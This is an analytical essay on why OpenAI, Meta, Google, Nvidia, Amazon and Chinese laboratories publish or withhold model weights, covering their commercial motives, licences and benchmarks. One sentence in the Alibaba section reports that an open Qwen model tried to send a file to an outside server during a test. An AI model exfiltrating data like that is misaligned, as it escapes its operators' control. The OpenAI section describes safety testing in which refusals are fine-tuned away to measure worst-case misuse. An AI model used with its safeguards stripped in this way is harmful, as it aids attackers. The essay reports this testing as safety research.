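OpenAI changed course partly in response to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which published a strong reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers) in January 2025. Within days Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. On 31 March he announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight model. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, gave the commercial reason that customers wanted to adapt models to special tasks, run them on their own premises and keep control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025). A hosted service cannot easily offer on-premises use or control over data.

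DeepSeek had also weakened one of OpenAI's arguments for staying closed. OpenAI used to say that Chinese firms would exploit open models to improve their own (Fortune, 2025). That argument is much weaker once Chinese firms publish models as good as the one OpenAI would release.

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion weights and runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, needs only 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. Both work with text only and carry the same Apache 2.0 licence as Mistral's Mixtral. OpenAI did not publish their training data. It also does not offer them through ChatGPT or its paid service for developers, so users have to run the models themselves or find another company to host them.

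The Decoder's *OpenAI releases its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 with gpt-oss* reports OpenAI's claim that the larger model came close to o4-mini, the smaller of the two closed reasoning models it had launched that April, and often beat the older GPT-4o. It was less reliable on facts than o4-mini, making up answers 49% of the time in OpenAI's test of questions about public figures, against 36% for o4-mini. Two days after the release, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which was better than all of these, and kept its weights private. OpenAI therefore gave away a model close to its second-best product just before replacing that product, when free rivals already existed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told VentureBeat that gpt-oss was "complementary to our other products."

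OpenAI had postponed the release in July to run more safety tests. Someone with the weights can train away a model's refusals and teach it new skills, so OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous gpt-oss could become in determined hands. Its researchers trained copies to be as capable as possible at harmful tasks in biology and in cybersecurity, and compared them with other models. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports two main results:

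- The altered gpt-oss still did worse than o3, the larger of OpenAI's April models. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" in both fields, "High" being the level at which its safety policy demands stronger safeguards.
- Compared with open-weight models that people could already download, gpt-oss might add slightly to what they could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier.

The second result estimates marginal risk and is the more relevant of the two, since attackers cannot download o3. OpenAI ran the tests on its own product, although the postponement suggests it was willing to let them delay a launch. A harder problem is that the tests used the training methods of 2025, while the weights will still be available to anyone who finds a better method later. The comparison with existing open models also gets easier to pass over time, because each release raises the baseline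 for the next. A series of small increases in capability could all pass even if one large increase would have failed.

### Restructuring and later releases

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its capped-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control, and Microsoft held about 27%. Microsoft announced that under the new terms OpenAI was "now able" to release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria. This suggests that the earlier contract had restricted such releases, although OpenAI had released gpt-oss two months before, presumably with Microsoft's consent.

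OpenAI has made little use of this freedom. On 29 October 2025 it published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that check messages against a policy the user writes, and on 22 April 2026 it published a small model that finds and masks personal data. Neither release competes with what OpenAI sells. None of the nine posts that OpenAI lists as releases between 9 July and 4 November 2026 announces an open-weight model. In June 2026 OpenAI filed preliminary papers to go public (AP, 2026). Going public would give it many more shareholders with an interest in its revenue.

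OpenAI has been more supportive of openness at other companies. When Washington discussed a ban on Chinese open-weight models in July 2026, Brockman told reporters that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). OpenAI later signed an open letter defending open weights. Microsoft organised the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

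### Funding, commercial value or fear of misuse

There are at least three plausible reasons why OpenAI closed its models: it depended on one large funder and one product, the models had become worth a lot of money, or it feared what people would do with them. The table compares each reason with the main events.

| Event | One funder, one product | Commercial value | Fear of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
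| Sutskever expects less openness (January 2016) | No: several donors, no product | No: nothing to sell | Yes |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-2 (February 2019) | No: Microsoft had not invested | Weakly: it was about to seek investors | Yes |
| OpenAI publishes GPT-2 in full (November 2019) | No: Microsoft had invested | Yes: it had no product based on GPT-2 | Yes: it had seen little misuse |
| OpenAI sells access to GPT-3 (June 2020) | Yes | Yes | Partly |
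| The GPT-4 report omits size and method (March 2023) | Yes | Yes | Weakly |
| OpenAI publishes gpt-oss (August 2025) | Weakly: it had more funders, but still sold access to models | Yes: free rivals were close | Yes: its tests found little added risk |

Commercial value best explains both which models OpenAI publishes and how its releases have changed over time. The company has charged for its best work while publishing speech recognisers, safety filters and a language model that its own products were about to overtake. Habibi's finding about a developer's lead would also suggest this pattern. But commercial value cannot explain why Sutskever wanted less openness in 2016, and it does not explain the caution over GPT-2 well.

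Fear of misuse explains those early events well, but it explains the GPT-3 period less well. If OpenAI had kept GPT-3's weights private mainly because they were dangerous, Altman would not have proposed in 2022 to publish an equally capable model to get ahead of Stability. Fear of misuse has since become a more believable reason for keeping weights private. In September 2026 OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Even a nonprofit with no revenue to protect might keep the weights of such a model private.

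OpenAI came to depend on Microsoft too late for that to have started the move to a paid service, but the dependence probably made the move harder to reverse. The best evidence is the exclusive licence of 2020 and the contract terms that the two companies loosened in 2025. They loosened those terms as OpenAI found other backers. The Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion funding round on the same day in March 2025 that Altman announced the open-weight model. This timing is consistent with concentrated funding leading to closure, but DeepSeek's success a few weeks earlier explains it equally well. Large funders also do not always want closed models. Microsoft, which earns money from hosting other companies' models, organised the 2026 letter in favour of open ones.

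Dependence on model revenue and the models' commercial value are also hard to tell apart in a single company. Investors gave OpenAI billions because its models looked valuable, and OpenAI then needed the models to earn that money back. Separating the two would require comparing OpenAI with a developer whose models became just as valuable but whose income came from something else.

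## Meta, Google, Nvidia and Amazon: firms that sell something else

Meta, Google, Nvidia and Amazon all made large profits before they had language models to sell, so they should be able to afford to give models away. All four have published weights, but Google keeps its best models closed, and Meta and Amazon have both changed their release policies while their main businesses stayed the same.

### Meta's Llama models

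Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising on Facebook, Instagram and its other services. When it introduced LLaMA in February 2023, it gave the weights only to researchers who applied, and only for non-commercial use. Someone posted the weights on a public forum about a week later. In July, Meta published Llama 2 and allowed commercial use too.

The Llama 2 licence had two unusual limits. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, which Meta could refuse. Very few companies were that large, and most of them competed with Meta. The licence also prohibited using Llama 2's outputs to improve any other language model. These limits make sense for a company that gives a model away to support its own products, since it gains nothing by helping rivals that sell similar products.

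In July 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights and performed nearly as well as the best closed models of the time. This is the strongest evidence for the complement argument, because Meta gave away the best model it had. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in an open letter that releasing Llama did not reduce Meta's revenue because the company did not sell access to models. Apple's rules for phone apps had limited what Meta could build, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. He also expected outsiders to improve Llama, as they had improved the data-centre designs that Meta had published.

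Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes two more of his arguments for openness. He expected competition to stay so close that publishing a model "isn't giving away a massive advantage". This is close to Habibi's condition that a firm releases its model when its lead is small. He also thought openness was safer, because governments and large institutions with the same models and more computing power could keep bad actors in check.

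Llama 4 followed in April 2025. Meta published two models and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, whose weights it never released. Many developers found the published models disappointing. In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

Zuckerberg's position on openness changed that summer. He wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced because of the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). A spokesperson said that Meta would keep publishing leading models but expected to train "a mix of open and closed models" (Inside Telecom, *Meta’s AI Ambitions Collide the Open-Source Dream*). Meta had nothing close to superintelligence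 at the time, so the warning can only have been about future models. The company had also just spent billions on a laboratory whose work it might want to charge for.

### Muse Spark, closed in April 2026 and open in October

Meta announced the new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 in *Introducing Muse Spark*, but did not publish the weights. By then it had some lead to protect. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one capability score, gives Muse Spark 155.1 and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released in January, 148.2. That lead of about 7 points was substantial, since OpenAI gained about 8 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. But twelve days after Meta's announcement, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 and halved the gap.

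Meta returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that runs on a single consumer graphics card and carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). On 15 October it released the much larger Muse Spark Open (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). This model has 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active at any moment, and fits on two high-end Apple desktop computers. It is a version of Muse Spark 1.2, a successor to the model that Meta had kept closed in April. Meta did not publish the weights of the more advanced Muse Wonder, which it had launched shortly before (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

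Meta is almost certainly the "major US lab" that Mozilla says returned to open weights in the six weeks before its September 2026 edition. Mozilla's introduction does not name the lab, but Meta's August release falls within those weeks, and eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* also calls it a return. No other large American developer fits as well, because Google had never stopped publishing small open models, OpenAI's return came a year earlier, and Amazon had not yet released one of its own.

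Zuckerberg explained the return to open releases in an essay published with Muse Glimmer. He warned against a few companies or governments controlling superintelligence, and he wanted American developers to stay ahead of Chinese ones. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that he also called for lower barriers to open models in the United States. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) gives the more practical reason that the new laboratory was now up and running. Axios had reported in April that Meta planned to resume open releases, so the closure may always have been temporary.

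The political reasons were as strong in April as in August, so they cannot explain the timing. Safety work could explain part of the delay. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and tested it for the most severe risks, and Zuckerberg promised that an independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases. But Meta also had less to lose by October, because it had a better model and other developers had already released strong open models. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Muse Spark Open scored 56.6% and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9%, according to Amazon's figures from December.

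Meta's business has changed too. It now offers developers a hosted service, the Meta Model API, and a coding product. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg promises free personal agents for billions of people and an auction where people can buy more computing power. In 2024 he could say that releasing a model cost Meta no revenue because it did not sell access. That is becoming less true, and Meta now behaves more like a company that sells models, publishing an older one and withholding the newest. Its new licence has what Meta calls "limited commercial terms", which let "many developers", though evidently not all, use the model for free.

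Meta's view of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, has also changed with its interests. In 2023 its licence prohibited distilling Llama 2. In August 2026 Zuckerberg defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). A developer trying to catch up has more to gain from that principle than one whose rivals are copying its models.

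### Google's small open models and closed Gemini

Google sells advertising, cloud computing and phone software, and it designs its own AI chips. Habibi's patent data suggest that Google has at least as many uses for language models as Meta does. If having many uses for a model were enough to make a company publish it, Google should have been at least as open as Meta.

But Google publishes the weights of only small models. Epoch AI's data include Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from April 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026 through hosted access only. Gemma 4 31B has 31 billion weights, about one twenty-sixth as many as Muse Spark Open. Small models can still be influential. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls Gemma 4 "a wild success" in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), a post in his newsletter Interconnects. He expects American open models to start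 regaining users from Chinese ones in early 2027, partly because of Gemma.

Google treated its earlier software in much the same way. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* cites investor Bill Gurley's 2011 description of search as Google's castle, with the free Android phone system and Chrome browser as moats around it. Google did not need to profit from Android or Chrome, because they stopped other companies from coming between it and its search users. In 2009, Google executive Jonathan Rosenberg wrote a memo that praised open systems but made an exception for search and advertising, the products that made Google's money. He said that publishing their code would hurt users.

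Google charges businesses and subscribers for Gemini and uses it to improve search. Its open model, Gemma, serves more to protect Google's business, since it keeps programmers familiar with the company's technology without replacing the product it sells. So a company can have several profitable businesses and still keep its best model closed, because the model has become one of those businesses.

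The complement argument could support either opening or closing Google's models, because both could help its cloud business. Free models could help Google sell more computing power, but a closed Gemini could also bring in customers who would otherwise have gone to Amazon or Microsoft. Someone would have to measure both effects to tell which decision the argument supports.

Google has supported openness more strongly in public than in what it chooses to release. Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* lists Google with Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft as backers of open-source AI, in contrast to Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's cloud business can benefit from other developers' open models even while Gemini stays closed.

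### Nvidia's models and its chips

Nvidia sells most of the chips that developers use to train and run large models. Interconnects describes it as the only company with an obvious commercial reason to publish models: people who build on open models buy chips, and Nvidia learns what they will need next.

An open model can pay for itself by raising Nvidia's sales slightly. As a rough calculation, suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop, and Nvidia keeps about 70 cents of each dollar of sales after paying to make its products. The model would then need to bring in about $1.4 billion of extra sales to cover its cost. That is less than 1% of Nvidia's sales in the financial year that ended in January 2026, which were more than $200 billion.

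Nvidia has no closed flagship model that its open Nemotron models could undercut. Like Google, it keeps closed the technology that earns its money, in its case its chip designs and most of CUDA, the software programmers use to run their work on its chips.

But a company that gains from open models does not need to make the best ones. Nvidia sells chips to people who run Kimi or Llama as well as to those who run its own Nemotron. It also sells huge numbers of chips to closed developers, and a free model as good as theirs could reduce the income those developers spend on chips. In a test run by Amazon, which competes with Nvidia in chips, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored only 3.7% on DeepSWE, against 74.2% for Amazon's own model. The gap was similar on AutomationBench-AA, an independently run leaderboard for automating office work, where Nemotron scored 3.0 and Amazon's model 70.0.

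The complement argument therefore predicts Nvidia's openness very well, but it gives little reason to expect Nvidia to release an open frontier model. Nvidia might still want to release one if the best open models came from laboratories that tuned them for a competitor's chips, as Chinese laboratories could do for Huawei.

### Amazon's Ergo

Amazon sells cloud computing through Amazon Web Services, designs its own Trainium chips, and runs the shopping business it is best known for. On 1 December 2026 it released Ergo, its first open-weight model developed in-house. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, of which 55 billion are active at any moment. Amazon built it mainly for programming and long office tasks. Customers can download it or rent it through Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models.

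Amazon (2026) ranks Ergo first among American open-weight models on all seven coding tests in its launch announcement. This table gives some of the scores, out of 100, with Kimi K3.1 Pro for comparison.

| Model | DeepSWE (programming) | AutomationBench-AA (office automation) | GDPval-AA (professional tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 77.9 | 73.3 | 89.0 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 74.2 | 70.0 | 86.2 |
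| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 67.3 | 45.6 | 88.4 |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 56.6 | 49.7 | 86.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 3.7 | 3.0 | 78.7 |

Ergo clearly leads other American models in programming and automation, but it is slightly behind two of them on professional tasks. Amazon ran most of the tests itself, though the AutomationBench-AA scores come from the independent leaderboard. It is reasonable to call Ergo the leading American open-weight model for the work Amazon designed it to do.

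Amazon says customers wanted an American open-weight model that they could run on their own hardware and adapt with their own data (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*). Before Ergo, a customer who wanted the most capable open model usually had to choose a Chinese one.

The release also helps Amazon sell computing power. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that the standard version on Bedrock produces more than 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, while a "Turbo" mode on Amazon's newest chips reaches 2,200. Only Amazon can offer Turbo mode, though anyone can download the weights. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), found it unclear how easily customers could run Ergo elsewhere at first.

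This is almost exactly what the complement argument predicts, but Amazon's earlier behaviour is harder to reconcile with it. Amazon's previous family of models, Nova, was closed, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*. Yet Amazon already had the world's largest cloud business and its own chips when it launched Nova in December 2024. Nova also did not lead the field, which should have been another reason to release its weights.

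The most likely reason for the change is that by late 2026 customers could get strong open models from several developers, which made it harder to charge for a closed model that was not among the best. Amazon had also formed the team that built Ergo only 11 months before the launch, and that team may have had a different view.

### Inkling, from a start-up

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in 2025 with money from investors. The company has no advertising, cloud or chip business to support it. Even so, in July 2026 it published the weights of its Inkling model under the Apache 2.0 licence, with none of the commercial limits that Meta had attached to Llama. This release counts against the view that only firms with other large businesses can afford to give models away. Amazon's comparison also lists a later model, Inkling 2 Small, as open-weight.

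The company does sell something else, a service called Tinker that lets customers adapt open-weight models to their own tasks without managing the computers themselves. A better open model gives people more reason to pay for Tinker, so Inkling can work as a complement even though the business behind it is small. Interconnects describes something similar at Moonshot and Z.ai, another Chinese developer. Both publish their models but still sell plenty of subscriptions to their coding services, because most people would rather use a cheap, convenient product than set up the model themselves.

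This is a broad reading of the complement argument. Almost every developer sells something besides the weights, even if it is only hosting, and if that counts, we should expect OpenAI to release its weights too. A more useful test is whether customers would still pay the developer if the weights were free. Tinker's customers pay for help adapting a model, which they need whether or not they can download it. Customers of a hosted model pay mostly for answers, which other hosts could then sell for less.

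Inkling may also have helped the company get noticed. Interconnects points out that one good open model can win users and influence without a marketing campaign or contracts with large businesses, and that many AI companies have raised money on less. This motive is stronger for a newcomer than for Google. It also makes it risky to predict future releases from Inkling, because a start-up that becomes well known by giving models away may later want to charge for them.

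### How well the complement argument fits

| Firm | What it sells | What it released | What it held back | Did the complement argument predict this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Advertising and, increasingly, AI services | Llama, Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark Open | Muse Spark until October 2026, Muse Wonder | It predicted Llama, but not the later closures |
| Google | Advertising, cloud computing, Gemini | Gemma | Gemini | Only for the small models |
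| Nvidia | Chips | Nemotron | Chip designs, most of CUDA | Yes |
| Amazon | Shopping, cloud computing, chips | Ergo | Nova | It predicted Ergo, but not Nova |
| Thinking Machines | A service for adapting models | Inkling | The systems behind that service | Only if a small complement is enough |

The argument explains releases better than closures, partly because it is only about whether a company can afford to publish a model, not whether it will. Meta had its advertising business and Amazon its cloud business throughout, so neither business can explain why the companies changed their policies.

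Interconnects gives one reason to doubt that complements can support open models for long. Competing near the frontier now costs billions of dollars, which is a lot to spend on making a complement cheaper. This objection is strong for a company that builds a model only to give it away, but weaker for Meta, which needs models for its own apps and would have to pay for training anyway. For Meta, the main drawbacks of release are the lost fees and the help it gives rivals.

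But Meta also has less reason to publish its own models when other developers publish good ones. In early 2023 there were few strong free alternatives to LLaMA, and Meta had to publish a model if it wanted outsiders to build on one. By 2026 its products could have used Kimi. Meta would still gain if programmers built on its own model, but it no longer had to publish one to avoid depending on OpenAI or Google.

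Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj hoped that a technology giant would choose openness, but worried that it might later change its mind. Meta chose openness and then changed its mind, publishing no large general-purpose language model for 18 months after Llama 4. People who wanted one could still get it from other developers, most of them Chinese.

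## China: many competing labs and open release

Most of the best open-weight models now come from China, where at least half a dozen developers publish them. These developers make money in different ways and have changed their release policies at different times, which makes them a useful comparison with the small, closely connected group of American companies that Fletcher and Khan studied. But American export controls limit the chips they can all buy, and the Chinese government could stop any of them from publishing a model.

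### The developers and who pays for them

The table draws mainly on Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026), a survey of Chinese developers.

| Developer | Main sources of money | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its founder's hedge-fund fortune, and possibly outside investors since late 2026 | Its main models |
| Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax | Investors and paying users | Their main models |
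| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud computing | Hundreds of Qwen models, but only one of its largest |
| Baidu | Search advertising and cloud computing | Ernie 4.5, after years of closed models |
| Tencent | Games and the messaging app WeChat | Mostly image, video and 3D models |
| ByteDance | Apps such as Douyin, the Chinese TikTok | Selected tools, models and data, but not its main Doubao models |

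DeepSeek is unusual among Chinese labs because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was paying for it himself when it published its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. AI Proem's *China and the US are Running a Different AI Race*, an analyst's essay from July 2025, cites an estimate that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on research and development for R1. Few labs can spend that much without promising someone a return. But DeepSeek may be losing its independence from investors. In November 2026 the business news outlet Yicai reported signs of a funding round of about 100 billion yuan (roughly $14 billion) from 31 investors, with Liang still in control.

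The start-ups had to raise money much earlier. Moonshot had reportedly raised about $500 million by the end of 2025. Around the same time, Z.ai (Zhipu) and MiniMax each published their best model yet and then announced plans to go public.

### Why Chinese laboratories publish their weights

Lambert, who has followed and visited these labs for years, argues in Interconnects that their main aim is to build the best model they can, as it is for OpenAI and Anthropic. He doubts that most of them hold openness as a principle. In his account, they turned to open release because they needed "adoption, attention, and feedback", especially from programmers around San Francisco. An American company might hesitate to send its data to an unfamiliar service in Beijing, but it could try an open model on its own computers.

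Attention also helped the start-ups raise money. According to AI Proem, American venture capital funds put $100 billion into AI in the first half of 2025, while Chinese start-ups across all industries raised barely $11 billion. Chinese investors wanted to see a working product and real users before investing. Z.ai and another start-up, Baichuan, got their largest investments from Alibaba and Tencent only after publishing strong models. Many founders also had a less commercial motive, according to the essay. They were tired of hearing that Chinese companies only copy.

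The shortage of chips reduces the revenue a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that a laboratory with few chips struggles to serve its users and train its next model at the same time. Suppose customers want 100 units of a model's output, but its developer has enough chips to supply only 40. If the developer publishes the weights, other companies can supply the remaining 60, and it loses no sales that it could have made. It loses money only if the competition forces it to lower the price of its own 40. A developer with enough chips for all 100 has much more to lose. Moonshot ran into this shortage when it had to stop accepting new subscribers after launching its Kimi K3 model in July 2026.

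Large companies have other reasons for releasing open models. Many customers run Qwen on cloud computing that Alibaba sells, so Qwen can be a complement to that business, just as Ergo can for Amazon. Baidu, whose chief executive had been publicly sceptical of open source, published the Ernie 4.5 models in 2025. It has its own AI chips and a free programming framework, PaddlePaddle, and open models could bring developers to both.

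Baidu changed its policy after DeepSeek published R1, and many other Chinese releases followed. Habibi's estimate would predict such a cluster, because a strong free model cuts every other developer's lead. At Tencent, for example, the AI division wanted to promote an in-house model, but the WeChat team used R1 because it was better. A company has little to gain from keeping its model private once its own staff prefer a free alternative. The cluster could also have a simpler cause, since R1 let every laboratory see at once how much attention an open release could bring.

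ByteDance faced the same pressure but kept its main models closed. Its Doubao app had more than 100 million daily users by December 2025, so it already had the adoption and feedback the start-ups were trying to get. This fits Lambert's account better than any explanation based on a national preference for openness.

### Alibaba's largest models

For years Alibaba published small and medium-sized Qwen models but offered its largest, the Max models, only through its cloud service. In July 2026, a few days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Alibaba said it would publish the weights of its next flagship, Qwen 3.8. Quartz (2026) reported on 3 August that the hosted version had launched and that the weights would follow a week later.

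Qwen, Alibaba's model team, did post the weights on Hugging Face that month and described the release as the first of a Max-class model. The model has 2.4 trillion weights, of which 95 billion are active at any moment. But the downloadable version handles only text and always reasons in writing before it answers. The hosted version, Qwen3.8-Max, also accepts images, can answer without that step, and comes with built-in tools.

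The licence also protects Alibaba's business. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) reports that companies selling access to the large model, or an AI work assistant based on it, need a separate licence if their revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12 months. Companies that use the model only internally do not. The restriction therefore applies mainly to large companies that compete with Alibaba's services, much like the restriction in Meta's Llama 2 licence.

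Alibaba then launched its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November 2026 through hosted access only (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Qwen 3.8 was the only earlier Max model whose weights Alibaba had published, although Stan contrasts the Qwen4-Max launch with "earlier Qwen flagships". The open release of Qwen 3.8 therefore looks more like an exception than a lasting change of policy.

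Alibaba's own test results suggest one reason for the reversal. On the programming test DeepSWE, Qwen3.8-Max scored 56.6%, well behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (73.0%) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (70.0%). Three months later, Qwen4-Max scored 75.7%, slightly ahead of Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 (74.2%). Alibaba published its flagship Qwen3.8-Max when that model trailed the closed models, and withheld Qwen4-Max when it had roughly caught up with some of them.

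However, Habibi's theory concerns a developer's lead over the best free model, and Qwen4-Max had no clear lead. Alibaba claimed that it beat Moonshot's open Kimi K3.1 Pro at programming, but on another test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 48.5 against 67.2 for Kimi K3.1. Alibaba may simply have decided that an exclusive flagship would bring more customers to its cloud than a free one. Safety may also have mattered. In October the Canadian developer Cohere reported that another open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test, and Alibaba emphasised new safety training when it launched Qwen4-Max.

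On 4 December TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported the release of a much smaller Qwen4 model, with 35 billion weights, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba now has nearly the same policy as Google, with small open models and a closed flagship. eWeek had described the commercial logic in August: developers start with a free small model, and some later need a larger one and pay Alibaba for it.

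### Export controls and copying on GitHub

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022, and Chinese open-weight models multiplied in the following years. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues look for a connection between the two by studying forks on GitHub. A fork is a copy of a project that a programmer makes in their own account, usually to use or change it.

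They counted forks in the weeks around four American policy events:

- the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidised American chip-making, on 9 August 2022;
- the first broad controls on advanced chips, on 7 October 2022;
- the expansion of those controls on 17 October 2023;
- a further revision on 2 December 2024.

For each project, they compared the number of forks each week with the number in the week before the event. They analyzed projects related to language models separately from other projects, and China separately from the United States.

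Across the events, forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the series for China and by 0.012 in the series for the United States. For 1,000 projects, that would be about 143 extra copies a week in China and 12 in the United States. The gap was widest around the events that directly restricted access to computing power. Jin and colleagues also subtracted the corresponding gap for other projects, to remove anything that affected all programming in one country, such as a holiday.

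They describe the result as an association, and there are several reasons not to read it as causal. The most important is that forks measure what programmers copy, not what laboratories publish. A Chinese programmer who copied Meta's code in 2023 would have added to the rise, but that copy cannot explain why DeepSeek published R1. Even if the controls caused all the extra copying, they might not have affected any laboratory's decision to release its weights.

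The study also has no direct record of where programmers were. It assigned each fork to a country by the hour it happened, counting hours up to 17 as China and later hours as the United States. If these hours are in Universal Time, as in GitHub's public records, the series for China covers 18 hours of the day, including the whole European working day and the morning in New York, while the American series covers only six. An equal increase in forks at every hour would then have produced a rise three times as large for China as for the United States. The reported rise was about twelve times as large, so the unequal hours cannot explain all of it, but the exact figures are weak evidence about the two countries.

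The timing of the events raises further doubts. The week before the October 2022 controls was China's National Day holiday, so Chinese programmers would probably have copied more projects the following week anyway. Subtracting the figures for other projects should correct for much of this, but the figures of 0.143 and 0.012 do not include that correction. DeepSeek also published its V3 model on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after the last event, and a popular new model would lead to many copies regardless of US policy.

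The study also found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers wrote more papers than before, relative to Americans, on ways to train and run models with less computing power, as one would expect if they were short of chips. But the study compared the number of papers rather than their share of each country's research, so general growth in Chinese AI research could have had a similar effect.

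A better test would compare Chinese labs that the controls affected to different degrees, such as those with and without large stocks of chips. If the controls encouraged openness, the labs with fewer chips should have published more of their best models. Moonshot and ByteDance may fit this pattern, but they also differ in size, age and number of users.

### What the laboratories gained

Chinese developers gained many users and quickly caught up with American developers in model downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* examined downloads from Hugging Face, counting each user at most once a day for each model. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, those from Chinese developers received 17.1% of downloads and those from American developers 15.8%. Over the whole period since 2020, the American share was 27.5% and the Chinese share 6.3%.

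Models published by individuals and international online groups accounted for more than half of the recent downloads. Many of these publishers repackage company models, so the national figures leave out some of the companies' influence. DeepSeek, with 9.6% of all downloads, and Qwen, with 4.6%, made up about five-sixths of China's share.

Companies' own figures are harder to interpret. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads for Qwen, but *Economies of Open Intelligence* counted only 2.2 billion for all models on Hugging Face over five years. Alibaba's figure is a year more recent, includes a second website and may include repeated automatic downloads. The number of models built on Qwen is a better sign of its influence. According to Hugging Face, more than 113,000 models on its site used Qwen as their base by mid-2025, compared with about 27,000 for Llama and 6,000 for DeepSeek.

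Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, looked at scientists instead. The study started with 21 million research articles and used trained classifiers to find about 157,000 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 whose authors had used a language model in their research, rather than only mentioning one or using it to edit the text. About 40% of these papers used a single family of models, such as GPT or Qwen. These "single-family" papers are the most informative because their authors had to choose, whereas researchers who compare many models will usually include Qwen whether or not they prefer it.

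In the first half of 2026, 44% of papers that used only one model family used an open-weight family, and 61% of those used a Chinese one. Qwen accounted for 83% of the papers using Chinese families. Chinese open-weight families therefore appeared in about 27% of all single-family papers. OpenAI's GPT models still led with 44%, down from 81% in 2023. Llama's share fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026.

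Much of this growth came from within China. After adjusting for date and field of research, Dunivin estimates that in 2026 authors at Chinese institutions chose a Chinese open-weight family in 37.1% of papers, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. They chose other countries' open models slightly less often, in 15.0% of papers against 18.5%, which suggests that they were not simply looking for openness. They may have preferred models that were cheap, good at Chinese and easy to get, but the study cannot separate these motives. It also counts every Qwen model as open-weight, including Alibaba's closed Max models.

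Scientists outside China use Chinese models in about 9% of their papers, up from an estimated 0.3% in 2023. Business use is harder to measure. Jin and colleagues found that American patents often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but hardly ever Qwen or DeepSeek. Yet researchers at American companies name the Chinese models in their papers. The companies' lawyers may prefer to leave these models out of patents, in which case patents understate how much American businesses use them.

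Open release brought Chinese laboratories the adoption and attention they wanted, but none of these figures measures income. A download earns the developer nothing unless the user later pays for something else.

### The state's part

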